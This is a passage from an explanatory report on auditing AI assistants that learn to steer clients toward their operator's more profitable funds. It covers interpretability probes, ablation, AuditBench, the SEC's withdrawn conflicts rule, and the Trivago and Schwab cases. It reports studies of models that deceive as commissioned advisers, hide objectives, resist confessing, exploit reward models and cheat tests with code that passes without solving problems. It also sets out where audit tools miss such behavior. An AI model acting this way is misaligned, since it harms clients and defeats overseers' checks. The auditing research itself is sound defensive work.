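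A model's written reasoning may not show whether it favors its operator's more profitable products, because models increasingly reach answers without writing down how. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic gives this as one reason for working on tools that read internal activity.

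### Building a margin probe

A probe for margin is a classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a product has a high profit margin for the operator. The investment firm sells too few funds to train one, so this example uses the retailer from earlier, which sells 100 products, half of them with high margins.

The auditor gives the model the same customer request each time, along with the description of one product, and saves the internal activity at the last word of the description. This is a list of several thousand numbers, a. The auditor labels each list "high margin" or "low margin" using the retailer's accounts. The probe then learns a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, and calculates

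P(high margin) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

where w · a means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

The auditor trains the probe on 80 of the products and tests it on the other 20, then repeats this with different groups of 20 until every product has been in a test group. Only the test scores count, because with thousands of numbers and just 80 examples, a probe can usually learn the training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

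### When the probe only reads the brand

Suppose the probe is right about 90 of the 100 products, and the retailer's house brand appears on 45 of the 50 high-margin products and 5 of the 50 low-margin ones. A rule that calls every house-brand product "high margin" and every other product "low margin" would also be right about 90 products, 45 of each type. The model represents brand names because it has just read them, so the probe could be detecting only the brand.

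Shuffling the margins within each brand can reveal this. The house brand still has 45 high-margin products after the shuffle, but not the same ones. The auditor should also shuffle the margins across all 100 products, to confirm that the test products were unseen. That second shuffle isn't enough on its own, because it breaks the link between brand and margin, so the accuracy of any probe should fall to about 50%, even if the probe reads only the brand. The table shows roughly what to expect from two imaginary models.

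| Margins used to train and test the probe | Model represents only the brand | Model also represents margin |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 90% | 97% |
| Shuffled within each brand | 90% | 90% |
| Shuffled across all products | 50% | 50% |

Only the gap between the top two rows is evidence of anything beyond the brand, and that gap can be small. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* trained a probe to predict whether a model would leave out a given ingredient. The probe was only 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a simple rule based on how often the model left out each ingredient, and it beat the rule for only two of the five ingredients. Even that gap was hard to interpret, because the model might have left out an ingredient that the dish never needed.

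The ten exceptions to the brand rule are also useful because a probe that reads only the brand will get all ten wrong. Ten products are too few for a firm conclusion. The auditor can invent more, with equal numbers of high- and low-margin products under each brand, so that the brand rule would score 50% on them.

Other proxies, such as the fee, need the same treatment. Because the assistant never receives the margin, any successful probe must be detecting something that the margin can be inferred from. To find out whether the model combines these clues into a single representation of what the operator earns, the auditor can train the probe on products whose brand reveals the margin and test it on products where only a different fact does, such as an agreement to share fees. If the probe still works, a shared representation becomes more likely.

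The auditor should also train the same kind of probe on the base model. If that probe works equally well, the firm's records probably didn't create the signal, although fine-tuning could still have taught the assistant to use it.

### Removing the signal

A model can represent a fact without using it. To test whether margin influences the advice, the auditor removes the probe's signal while the model is working and checks whether its recommendations change. One way is to replace the activity a with

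a′ = a − [(w · a) / (w · w)] w

After this change, w · a′ is zero, so the probe gives the same reading for every product.

Suppose the assistant picks the higher-margin product in 70% of cases where two products suit the customer equally well, but in only 54% after the auditor removes the margin signal. When the auditor instead removes the direction found by a probe trained on shuffled margins, the figure is 69%, so the drop to 54% isn't just a result of disturbing the model. But if the margin probe partly reads the brand, the auditor has also removed some information about the brand. The auditor can separate the effects of margin and brand by repeating the test on high-margin products from other brands.

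If the recommendations stay at 70%, the assistant may not be using the signal, or it may hold the same information elsewhere in its activity. An intervention that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that works.

### An investment adviser in the laboratory

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) combined a test on unseen situations with an intervention, although they were looking for deception rather than a representation of margin. They gave four open models five tasks in which deceiving someone was advantageous, without telling the models to deceive. In one task, the model was an investment adviser who earned commission. The product with the highest commission also had the lowest expected return and the highest risk, and the researchers counted recommending it as deceptive.

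These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often the result was deceptive. If adding one sentence raised the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points, they treated that sentence as the point where the model committed to deceiving.

They then trained classifiers to recognize these points in four of the tasks and tested them on the fifth. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classifiers that used only the words scored between 0.47 and 0.54. Those that used internal activity scored between 0.65 and 0.71, and adding information about which earlier words the model was drawing on raised the best score to 0.76. Only the internal signal carried over to a new task, and a detector based on it would still make many mistakes.

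For the intervention, the researchers used only a card game to select a small set of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. They replaced the activity of these heads with activity from an honest version of the same reasoning. In the other four tasks, this made the deceptive sentence 31 to 77% less likely, depending on the model. Replacing the activity of randomly chosen heads typically reduced its likelihood by less than 15%. A brief intervention while one model was writing freely had a smaller effect, lowering its deception rate from 63.0% to 51.9%.

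The investment task resembles the choice between Fund A and Fund B, but the models in it could see the commission. The scoring also counts an honest mistake as deception if the model picks the worst product. Only 16 to 58% of the deceptive answers, depending on the model, contained a clear point of commitment. An assistant that has learned to favor Fund A might lean toward it from the first sentence, leaving no sudden change to find.

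### Tools that don't need a label

A probe can find only what the auditor trains it to look for. Several other tools are more open-ended.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature for "the company's own products" activated whenever the assistant compared funds, the auditor would have a reason to investigate. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, so the auditor could ask it what the assistant is taking into account.

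An auditor can also compare the assistant's internal activity with the base model's on the same text. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used such differences to identify the subject a model had been fine-tuned on, much more accurately than by questioning the model. For the investment firm's assistant, this method would probably identify the subject as investment funds, which the auditor already knows. The auditor would still have to find out whether the assistant prefers certain funds.

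*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, which introduced KnownLieBench, includes a small pilot using the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words the model is inclined to say. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B on 16 short cases about whether a customer was entitled to something. They measured how strongly each model's internal activity favored "yes" over "no", once with an honest prompt and once with a prompt that told the model to deny the claim.

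The two prompts produced similar readings at the customer's question, but when the models began to answer, the reading was lower with the deceptive prompt. Qwen's internal activity also differed between entitled customers and others before it answered, so the relevant information was present in the model. The researchers caution that the readings don't show what a model believes or what caused the denial. The deceptive prompt also stated the desired answer, so this tested instructed behavior.

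### How often the tools succeed

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of these methods with human auditors, a blind exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found it. According to Lamerton and Roger, sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but direct questioning under realistic conditions never did. The exercise shows that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but it involved only one model, and nobody can repeat it with auditors who already know the answer.

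AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests. All the models were trained to be less likely to reveal their behavior. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

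| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change internal activity did worse than the best questioning techniques. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. The honesty adjustment did harm because it made models admit to problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

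Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An investigator who knows the subject might have used the clue better. In another case, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI regulation, and the agent's success at finding a bias against such rules rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

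Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59% on the same benchmark with their introspection adapter, compared with 44% for the best tool that reads internal activity. The best other method scored 53% in their test, lower than the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report, so the adapter's real advantage may be small.

Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that monitor internal activity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about AI monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

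### Why a sales bias may be harder to find

The AuditBench results are probably too optimistic for learned steering, because the 58.0% comes mostly from models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on those models, perhaps because they could reproduce parts of the descriptions. The benefit was much smaller for models that had learned from example conversations. The investment firm's assistant also learned from conversations that contain no description of its bias.

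In other respects, the firm's assistant should be easier to examine, because nobody trained it to deny favoring Fund A and its behavior appears in ordinary use. Without special tools, the AuditBench agent reliably found a model's habit of promoting itself, which is probably the closest of the 14 behaviors to favoring a company's products.

Each planted behavior can also be described in one sentence, so the agent can guess it and a judge can check the guess. A sales bias may consist of many small habits, such as mentioning in-house funds first, describing them more warmly and adding warnings to the alternatives. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 exercise, which had learned 52 related behaviors. The adapter's reports covered 16 of them but never the objective that connected them. An auditor might similarly learn that the assistant describes Fund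 A warmly without learning that it favors the firm's funds in general.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that their planted models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems developed more gradually, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognizable part of a model's internal activity. A firm's sales records also teach the assistant about taxes, account types and how to speak to clients, so a comparison with the base model would pick up all of those changes along with the bias.

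As with the training records, a weak preference is hard to notice in a small sample. If the assistant chooses the more profitable of two equally suitable products 70% of the time, an automated auditor that asks about 20 such pairs would see it chosen 14 times on average. A model with no preference would choose it 14 or more times in about 6% of such tests. Most automated auditors look for individual answers that seem wrong, and would find none here because both products in each pair are equally suitable.

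Auditors can measure how weak a preference their tools can detect. They could train three copies of the firm's base model to choose in-house products in 90, 70 and 55% of cases where the options are equally suitable, then run the same tools on these and on a copy with no preference. If the tools detect the preference in the 90% copy but can't tell the 55% copy from the neutral one, finding nothing in the real assistant would rule out only a strong preference.

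## The test the US securities regulator proposed and withdrew

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, proposed a rule that would have made firms test their technology for favoritism toward themselves, whether or not anyone had intended it. The commissioners voted three to two to release the proposal for public comment. The SEC withdrew it two years later.

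The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) describes a chatbot similar to the assistant that recommends Fund A. The chatbot is trained to mimic past conversations between firms and investors, so it could inherit any tendency in those conversations to put the firm first. The firm could make this worse by favoring conversations that had earned it more, such as those in which an adviser overcame a client's resistance. The investment firm would be doing much the same if it trained its assistant only on conversations that ended in a sale.

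### Three steps

The rule would have covered any technology that predicts or guides investment behavior, if a firm used it in dealing with investors. That would have included large language models and even a spreadsheet that suggests how to divide money among types of investment. It would have covered a chatbot that answers questions about what to buy, but not one that only resets passwords. If an adviser emailed a client a model's suggestion, that would also have counted as using the model with an investor.

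For each technology, the firm would have had to do three things:

1. Evaluate how it uses the technology, or could foreseeably use it, and identify any conflict of interest. This includes testing before first use, before any material modification, and periodically afterward.
2. Determine whether each conflict puts the interests of the firm or its staff ahead of investors' interests.
3. Promptly eliminate any conflict that does, or neutralize its effect.

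The firm would also have had to record when and how it tested each technology, what conflicts it found, what it changed, and why it judged the remaining conflicts harmless. SEC examiners could then have checked the firm's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

### Any interest, at any weight

Under the proposal, a conflict would exist whenever a technology factored in any of the firm's interests, however little weight they carried. The SEC chose this broad definition because a firm may not know whether its interests affect the result. If an algorithm uses three factors and one is the firm's revenue, the effect is likely to be obvious. If it uses thousands, the firm may need a test to find out whether that one factor changes the result. The first step would therefore have identified many harmless conflicts, which the second step would then have cleared.

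For example, an adviser's financial model might include both a client's likely return from an investment and the performance fee the adviser would earn. Including the fee would count as a conflict of interest, but the adviser could keep using the model if the client did at least as well as they would with the fee left out. If the model rejected good investments because the fee was too low, the adviser would have to fix the problem.

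### Favoritism that nobody intended

The SEC intended testing to catch practices that a technology had copied from the firm. It warned that if a firm already considers its own income when it deals with investors, technology that replicates the firm's practices may do the same. A test could reveal this even when the source code and documentation don't.

Bad data could have a similar effect. Suppose the firm updates the fees of its own funds but keeps old, higher fees on file for competitors' funds. A model built only to find the cheapest fund could then wrongly recommend the firm's own. The SEC would have treated this as a conflict, even though nobody designed the model to favor the firm. To rule out this explanation, an auditor of the investment firm's assistant should also check what fee it has on file for Fund B.

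The SEC also discussed neural networks, which include language models. If a network's training data included the effect on the firm's revenue or profit, the firm would have to examine whether the network's outputs favored the firm's interests over investors' and whether those outputs changed over time.

For complex systems, the SEC suggested A/B testing, which it described as running a model on two datasets with a single difference between them. A firm could use this to find out what the model is optimizing, and whether any of the factors are the firm's interests or proxies for them. For the assistant, the two datasets could be two catalogs with the fund names swapped, or two sets of training records, one of them without the commissioned advisers' conversations. (The earlier section on changing product facts covers the statistics.)

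Models can also drift: their results change when they process data unlike their training data. The SEC noted that constant optimization can create a feedback loop that magnifies small biases. Drift alone would not have counted as a material modification, so it would not automatically have triggered a new test. A firm that knew its model was prone to drift might have needed to test more often, but the proposed rule set no schedule.

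This left a gap for a firm that retrains its assistant every year on its own sales data. In the earlier example, one round of retraining raised Fund A's share of recommendations from 70% to 74% without a change to the program. The SEC asked the public whether a material change in the data alone should count as a material modification, but it withdrew the proposal without settling the question.

Many firms license models from other companies and can't see how the models work. The SEC's proposed rule would still have applied to them. They could have relied on the supplier's documentation if it was detailed enough, but the SEC stressed that testing would then matter more.

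For models whose results nobody could trace, the SEC suggested that firms add "explainability" features, which make a model give reasons for its results, or restrict who could use the model and for what. The first suggestion looks weak for language models, which predicted their own behavior poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. The SEC thought firms could build explainability features, but asked the public whether that was right.

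Firms would also have been responsible for harmful conflicts that they reasonably should have identified. Without this standard, a firm could have avoided the third step by not looking carefully for conflicts. The investment firm paid the commission on Fund A, so it could not plausibly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

### Fund A and Fund B under the rule

One of the SEC's examples is a robo-adviser, an automated investment service, that steers people into the firm's own funds when cheaper or more suitable ones are available. The assistant similarly steers people toward its operator's more profitable products, but it learned to do so from sales records, which makes each step of the test harder to apply.

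The first step is hard to apply because the assistant never sees a profit figure. The rule doesn't mention proxies, so the firm could argue that the assistant has only learned to repeat a name and doesn't take the firm's interests into account. But in explaining the rule, the SEC told firms to test for proxies and counted indirect consideration of revenue as a conflict, which supports the opposite reading. Under that reading, an examiner would not have needed to show that the assistant had learned an objective.

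The second step is easy to apply to these two funds. According to the SEC, an algorithm fails if it tends to show the firm's most profitable products more prominently than alternatives "of equal or better quality". Fund A holds the same shares as Fund B and charges nine times as much, so the assistant fails.

The third step is harder. The SEC suggested removing any data that would let the robo-adviser identify the firm's own funds. But the assistant needs the fee to give good advice, and the fee could still identify Fund A. The SEC warned that replacing one factor with a proxy for it would not eliminate the conflict.

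The firm could instead neutralize the conflict with what the SEC called a counterweight, such as giving more weight to cost. Suppose a simple robo-adviser scores funds that follow the same index like this:

score = 0.5 × own − w × fee

Here "own" is 1 for the firm's funds and 0 for others, the fee is in percent, and w is the weight on cost. If w is 0.5, Fund A scores 0.05 and Fund B scores −0.05, so the robo-adviser picks Fund A. Raising w to 1 changes the scores to −0.40 and −0.10, so it picks Fund B. But if the firm also sells a fund that charges 0.30%, that fund scores 0.20 and beats Fund B, which charges a third as much. A weight on cost that corrects the choice between one pair of products can fail for another, so the firm would have to test many pairs. In this case it would do better to remove the 0.5 weight on "own".

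A language model has no single number like w to adjust, so the firm would have to retrain the assistant on corrected advice or add a separate program that compares fees before the client sees an answer. The SEC would also have accepted having trained staff review the advice and pass on only what they judged free of harmful conflicts. That could work for Fund A if the reviewers also saw Fund B's fee. It would not work for equally suitable products, because no single answer would look wrong.

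### No threshold for the examiner

The SEC said that the rule did not prescribe "strict numerical weights" and that each decision would depend on the facts and circumstances. This flexibility suits a rule that covers both spreadsheets and neural networks, but it would have left examiners without a clear way to judge a small preference.

Suppose an assistant picks the in-house product in 53% of cases where two products are equally good for the client. In a test of 400 cases, that is only 1.2 standard errors above 50%, which the firm could reasonably attribute to chance. In a test of 10,000 cases, it is 6 standard errors above 50%, and chance is not a plausible explanation. The proposal set no minimum number of cases, so the same assistant could pass or fail depending on how many the firm chose to run.

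It is also unclear what the firm should have concluded from the smaller test. The SEC wrote that if a firm can't determine that its technology doesn't put the firm first, it should generally treat the conflict as harmful. The smaller test, with 400 cases, can't rule out a preference of 53%. Under a strict reading, the firm would have to fix a bias it had not found, but a lenient examiner might accept the result as a pass.

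The proposal included no suitability benchmark either. "Equal or better quality" is clear when two funds hold the same shares. If the in-house fund costs more but comes with a human adviser, the firm and the examiner could disagree about which fund is better, and the proposal gave no way to settle the disagreement.

### Breadth and existing duties

The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents the fund industry, objected in *SEC Proposal Slams the Brakes on Tech Progress* that the rule would apply to robo-advice, educational material, basic spreadsheets and the systems managers use to run portfolios. It also cited a warning by SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda that the rule could cover even a calculator.

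ICI's best argument was against the proposed definition of a conflict. Every business considers its own interests when it uses technology, but those interests don't necessarily clash with its customers'. The SEC had anticipated part of this objection. Its proposal would have let firms use simple checks for simple tools and required them to fix a conflict only if it put the firm's interests first. But firms would still have had to examine and document many harmless conflicts to find the few that mattered.

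The two Republican commissioners, Uyeda and Hester Peirce, argued that existing rules covered the problem, as reported in InvestmentNews' *Concerns percolate about how SEC’s AI proposal aligns with Reg BI* (2023). Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, which means they may not put their own interests ahead of their clients'.

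That argument is strong in the assistant's case, because recommending Fund A is plainly investment advice. The fiduciary duty also covers unintended bias, because it requires advisers to eliminate or disclose any conflict that might incline them, even unconsciously, to give advice that isn't disinterested.

Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, replied that technology can influence investors without making a recommendation, for example through prompts in a trading app, and that existing protections may not apply in those cases. This is a good reason for a new rule on prompts, but it doesn't explain why advice needed a new rule too.

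The SEC's better argument for covering advice was that firms may not know about a conflict unless they actively look for it. Existing rules often let a firm deal with a conflict by disclosing it, but the investment firm can't disclose a preference it hasn't discovered. The SEC also doubted that disclosure would help with complex models, since a general warning would be too vague to be useful and one with every message would be too frequent. One lawyer told InvestmentNews that firms would therefore lose some of their usual ways of dealing with conflicts.

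ICI also called the risks hypothetical. The SEC pointed to a case against Charles Schwab that settled in 2022. It alleged that the company had preset its "no fee" robo-adviser portfolios to hold a certain share in cash because this guaranteed revenue for an affiliate. If so, the harm to investors was real, but the company set up the steering deliberately, so the case is not evidence that models learn from past sales to favor firms.

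### Cost

ICI estimated that the rule could cost $30 billion in its first ten years. The SEC's figures, which covered about 18,000 firms, were lower. The SEC assumed that a tenth of those firms used complex technology.

| Cost per firm | Simple technology | Complex technology |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and fixing conflicts, initially | $11,150 | $156,100 |
| Testing and fixing conflicts, each year | $5,575 | $78,050 |
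| Written policies, reviews and records, each year | $43,417 | $43,417 |

If every firm paid these amounts, with no overlap between them, the total over ten years would be roughly $10 billion. About three quarters would pay for written policies, reviews and records, and the rest for testing and fixing conflicts. For a firm with simple technology, the paperwork would cost nearly eight times as much each year as the testing. A cheaper rule could therefore have kept the tests and cut the documentation, or excluded simple tools.

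These estimates leave out the benefits that investors would lose if firms gave up useful technology. The SEC acknowledged that firms might give up even technology that had no conflict of interest, because they might have no practical way to prove that it had none.

### Whether any firm could clear a language model

The SEC's proposal would have required a firm to identify any conflict associated with its use of a model, including any interest of its own that the model took into account, however slightly. This would have been hardest with large language models. A model trained on much of the internet has probably read the firm's advertising and many articles that mention its products, and nobody can trace how each of these affects an answer. The SEC accepted that evaluating some models might be "difficult or impossible", and that firms unable to identify all the conflicts would probably fail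 to comply.

The regulator said firms could change the model, limit its use, apply a counterweight or stop using it. The first three options might reduce a bias, but they would not prove that no conflict remained. A cautious firm might well have stopped using the model, even if it gave better advice than the firm's human staff.

The SEC considered exempting technologies that use large datasets, such as a chatbot trained on much of the internet, if the firm had no reason to believe the data favored its interests. It objected that investors would have to rely on a firm's belief that its technology was unbiased, even though the firm could have tested it. It also objected that firms would have a reason to avoid testing, because a bad result would end the exemption.

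Both objections are persuasive, and the second applies especially well to learned steering, which a firm can easily overlook. But the SEC could have exempted the base model's training data and still required tests of the finished assistant. The firm would then have had to show that the assistant doesn't favor in-house funds over equally good outside ones, without tracing the influence of the whole internet. It could have tested this by swapping the funds' names, which would catch a preference from either the internet or the firm's 10,000 records. The test would still have needed a minimum number of cases and a limit on how large a preference is acceptable.

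### The withdrawal

The SEC announced on June 12, 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, effective June 17, along with more than a dozen others from earlier years. In *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC stated that it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them. It will publish a new proposal if it later wants to regulate in one of these areas. The announcement doesn't address the arguments about testing, so the withdrawal is not a finding that the tests would have failed.

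The SEC doesn't appear to have proposed a replacement. Its head of investment management has told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). *By creating a new AI and exams position* (Nicodemus, 2026) reports that the agency has created a post covering AI and examinations. SEC examiners now reportedly ask how firms train and supervise staff who use AI (InvestmentNews, *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training*, 2026). Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of investment advice given through AI agents.

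## How regulators examine recommendation systems today

The SEC withdrew its proposal to make investment firms test their own technology for favoritism, so US regulators still rely on older laws about advice and honest dealing. Those laws give examiners much better access to a firm than outside testers have, but they rarely require anyone to run a name swap or an outcome test.

### What an examiner can demand

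SEC examiners can inspect the records of any broker or adviser registered with the agency, whereas a journalist who tests the investment firm's assistant sees only its answers. The examiners can ask for the commission schedule, the training data, old versions of the model, logs of real conversations and reports of internal experiments. They normally also interview staff.

The commission schedule shows which fund pays more, and with old versions of the model the examiner can compare the assistant's answers to the same questions before and after retraining. Internal experiments may be the most useful evidence. If the firm tested two versions of the assistant on live clients before choosing one, its report probably compares the revenue from each and may also show which funds clients bought.

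The company that supplied the base model usually isn't registered with the SEC, so examiners can't inspect it the way they inspect the firm that uses the model. They may also find that the firm overwrote last year's model when it retrained, or never kept the assistant's answers.

### An order of requests for Fund A and Fund B

An examiner should start with evidence that could disappear, then move from cheap requests to expensive ones.

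| Request | What the examiner learns |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep every model version, log and training record | Nothing yet, but the next retraining can't destroy evidence |
| 2. Product list, fees and pay schedules | On $10,000, Fund A costs the client $80 a year more than Fund B and earns the firm $65 more |
| 3. Conversation logs and system prompts | How often the assistant recommends Fund A, and whether any instruction tells it to |
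| 4. Use of the assistant and its base model | Whether swapping the funds' names changes the advice, and whether fine-tuning caused this |
| 5. Training records and the training target | Whether the assistant copied commissioned advisers or learned from purchases |
| 6. Internal experiments, launch reports and complaints | What the firm knew, and when |
| 7. Interviews | Why the firm chose that target, and what staff did about any warnings |

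The second and third requests might take only a few days and could be enough to show that clients are getting bad advice. If the assistant recommends Fund A to people who could have bought Fund B, and nothing about those people explains the choice, the advice is wrong whatever caused it. The examiner should pick the sample of conversations, since the firm might choose flattering ones. If the logs contain a prompt that favors in-house funds, the case is one of instructed steering, and the examiner can go straight to the staff who wrote the prompt.

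The fourth and fifth requests are meant to find the cause, which the firm needs to know before it can fix the problem. Interviews work better at the end, when engineers can probably help explain a chart showing that the assistant favors some funds. Engineers who haven't seen the figures may honestly say that it treats all funds alike.

### The case against Trivago

An Australian case shows in unusual detail how a regulator can analyze a ranking. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices. For each hotel, Trivago collected prices from several booking sites and displayed one of them in large green type. Its television advertisements promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". Each booking site bid a fee that it would pay Trivago for every click on its offer, and Trivago hid offers whose fee fell below a minimum.

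The ACCC began with a formal request for information. Trivago replied that people had clicked on a green offer in about 20 million sessions and had seen the list of further deals in only 4.7 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020). The judge used these figures as evidence of how prominent the green offer was. The court also had internal emails, including one in which an employee wrote that font sizes and colors had "a significant impact on user behaviour".

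Trivago's algorithm gave each offer a score, and the offer with the highest score got the green spot. The inputs that mattered most were the price of the room, the fee per click and a "priority modifier" that adjusted the fee. The algorithm did not use anything else about the offer, such as free breakfast or free cancellation.

Each side hired a computer scientist, and both analyzed Trivago's data for three dates and four cities. Bajanov, for the ACCC, trained a machine-learning model to predict which offer would win, then measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. Parkes, for Trivago, changed the inputs to the company's actual formula and measured how often the winner changed. The table shows the range of importance each expert gave to the three inputs across the three dates.

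| Input | Bajanov: predicting the winner | Parkes: changing the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the room | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Fee per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Suppose three sites offer the same room for $200, $200 and $201, and the third pays the highest fee and wins. Because the prices hardly differ, the fee predicts the winner and price looks irrelevant, but the third site would probably lose if it raised its price to $300. Parkes compared this to apartments in his neighborhood, where rents are so similar that natural light seems to matter more than rent. The judge decided that the two methods addressed different questions and that he didn't need to choose between them, because the fee was a very significant factor even by Parkes's figures.

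The choice of method would matter much more for the investment firm's assistant. An examiner who used Bajanov's method on the logs, with margins added from the firm's accounts, could find that margin predicts the recommendations. Parkes's method would show no effect of margin, because margin isn't an input that the examiner can change. The firm could accurately report that result and present it as proof that its assistant ignores profit. The examiner would have to change the fund's name or issuer instead of its margin.

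### Two thirds of the listings

The experts agreed that in 66.8% of listings, Trivago had given the green spot to a more expensive offer when a cheaper one existed. No outside tester could have calculated this figure, because the calculation includes offers that Trivago received but never displayed.

The figure makes the price difference sound larger than it was. The green offer was within 1% of the cheapest price in 63.1% of listings, including the third of listings where it was the cheapest. It was more than 10% above the cheapest price in only about 11%. But the experts also found that when the green offer wasn't the cheapest, it carried a higher fee for Trivago than the cheapest offer did in 95.9% of cases.

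Trivago argued that the more expensive offers were better in other ways. Parkes searched the site on three days and found 85 listings in which the green offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. The two offers usually differed in extras such as breakfast or free cancellation, and where the difference was statistically significant, it favored the green offer. Since the algorithm had no data on these extras, Parkes concluded that the fees must carry information about quality, because booking sites bid more for offers that people were likely to book.

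Unmeasured quality, which complicates the observables test, was also a problem in the Trivago case. Neither expert could see how booking sites set their bids. Parkes hadn't estimated what the extras were worth, and he had left out the offers that Trivago hid. Trivago said the priority modifier reflected the quality of a booking site's web page, but it called no employees to testify, so the judge refused to assume this was true. An investment firm that defends Fund A by pointing to better service should expect to have to prove that the service is better.

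### The ruling and the penalty

The judge ruled in January 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers. The company appealed and lost, as the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads* reports. The same judge set the penalty at A$44.7 million in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million.

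Over nearly three years, people clicked about 57 million times on green offers that weren't the cheapest. Those clicks earned Trivago at least A$53 million more than clicks on the cheapest offers would have. Consumers paid about A$30 million more for their rooms, after accounting for cancellations. Trivago's extra revenue was larger than consumers' loss because booking sites paid for every click, and only about 3% of the clicks that Trivago could track led to a booking. Trivago calculated that its profit on the extra revenue was A$1.7 million, but the judge treated both revenue and profit as relevant.

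An examiner could do similar arithmetic for the investment firm. If 4,200 clients each put $10,000 into Fund A on the assistant's advice, together they would pay $336,000 more in fees each year than they would in Fund B, and the firm would keep $273,000 more each year.

### Schwab's cash

The robo-adviser in the SEC's 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab kept between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab's own bank lent this money out at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients. The profit from this was almost $46 million by 2018, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel.

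Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. But the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) states that the company's own analyses showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money without reducing their risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

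With those analyses on file, the SEC had no need to work out what an algorithm had learned.

### When nobody decided to steer

Such documents may not exist for learned steering. An examiner could read every email at the investment firm and find nobody who wanted the assistant to favor Fund A. The closest evidence might be two documents with ordinary business reasons behind them: a commission plan written years earlier for human advisers, and a memo recording that the firm chose purchases as the training target because it could measure them quickly.

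Evidence of what the firm noticed later is more promising. If a launch report showed that Fund A's sales rose after the assistant went live, and nobody asked why, the examiner could argue that the firm had a fair chance to find the problem. After the examiner reports the bias, the firm can no longer say it didn't know.

The case against Trivago shows that a regulator can win without proving a bad motive. The judge only had to decide what the site led people to believe and whether that was true. He found that the company had designed its algorithm and advertisements deliberately, but he did not decide whether it had meant to mislead anyone, and he doubted that the evidence was enough to show that it had. The US ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, doesn't require intent either.

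But this approach depends on what the firm has told its clients. If the firm advertises "unbiased advice", the figures for Fund A could show that the claim is false. The case is much weaker if the assistant says only "You could consider Fund A".

Duties of care and loyalty apply whether or not a firm advertises. In 1963 the US Supreme Court held that the SEC could act against an investment adviser for hiding a conflict of interest without proving intent to harm clients. An examiner who finds that a model has learned to steer customers toward more profitable products should rely on these duties, because the more serious fraud charges usually require proof that someone acted knowingly or recklessly.

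### Brokers and advisers in the United States

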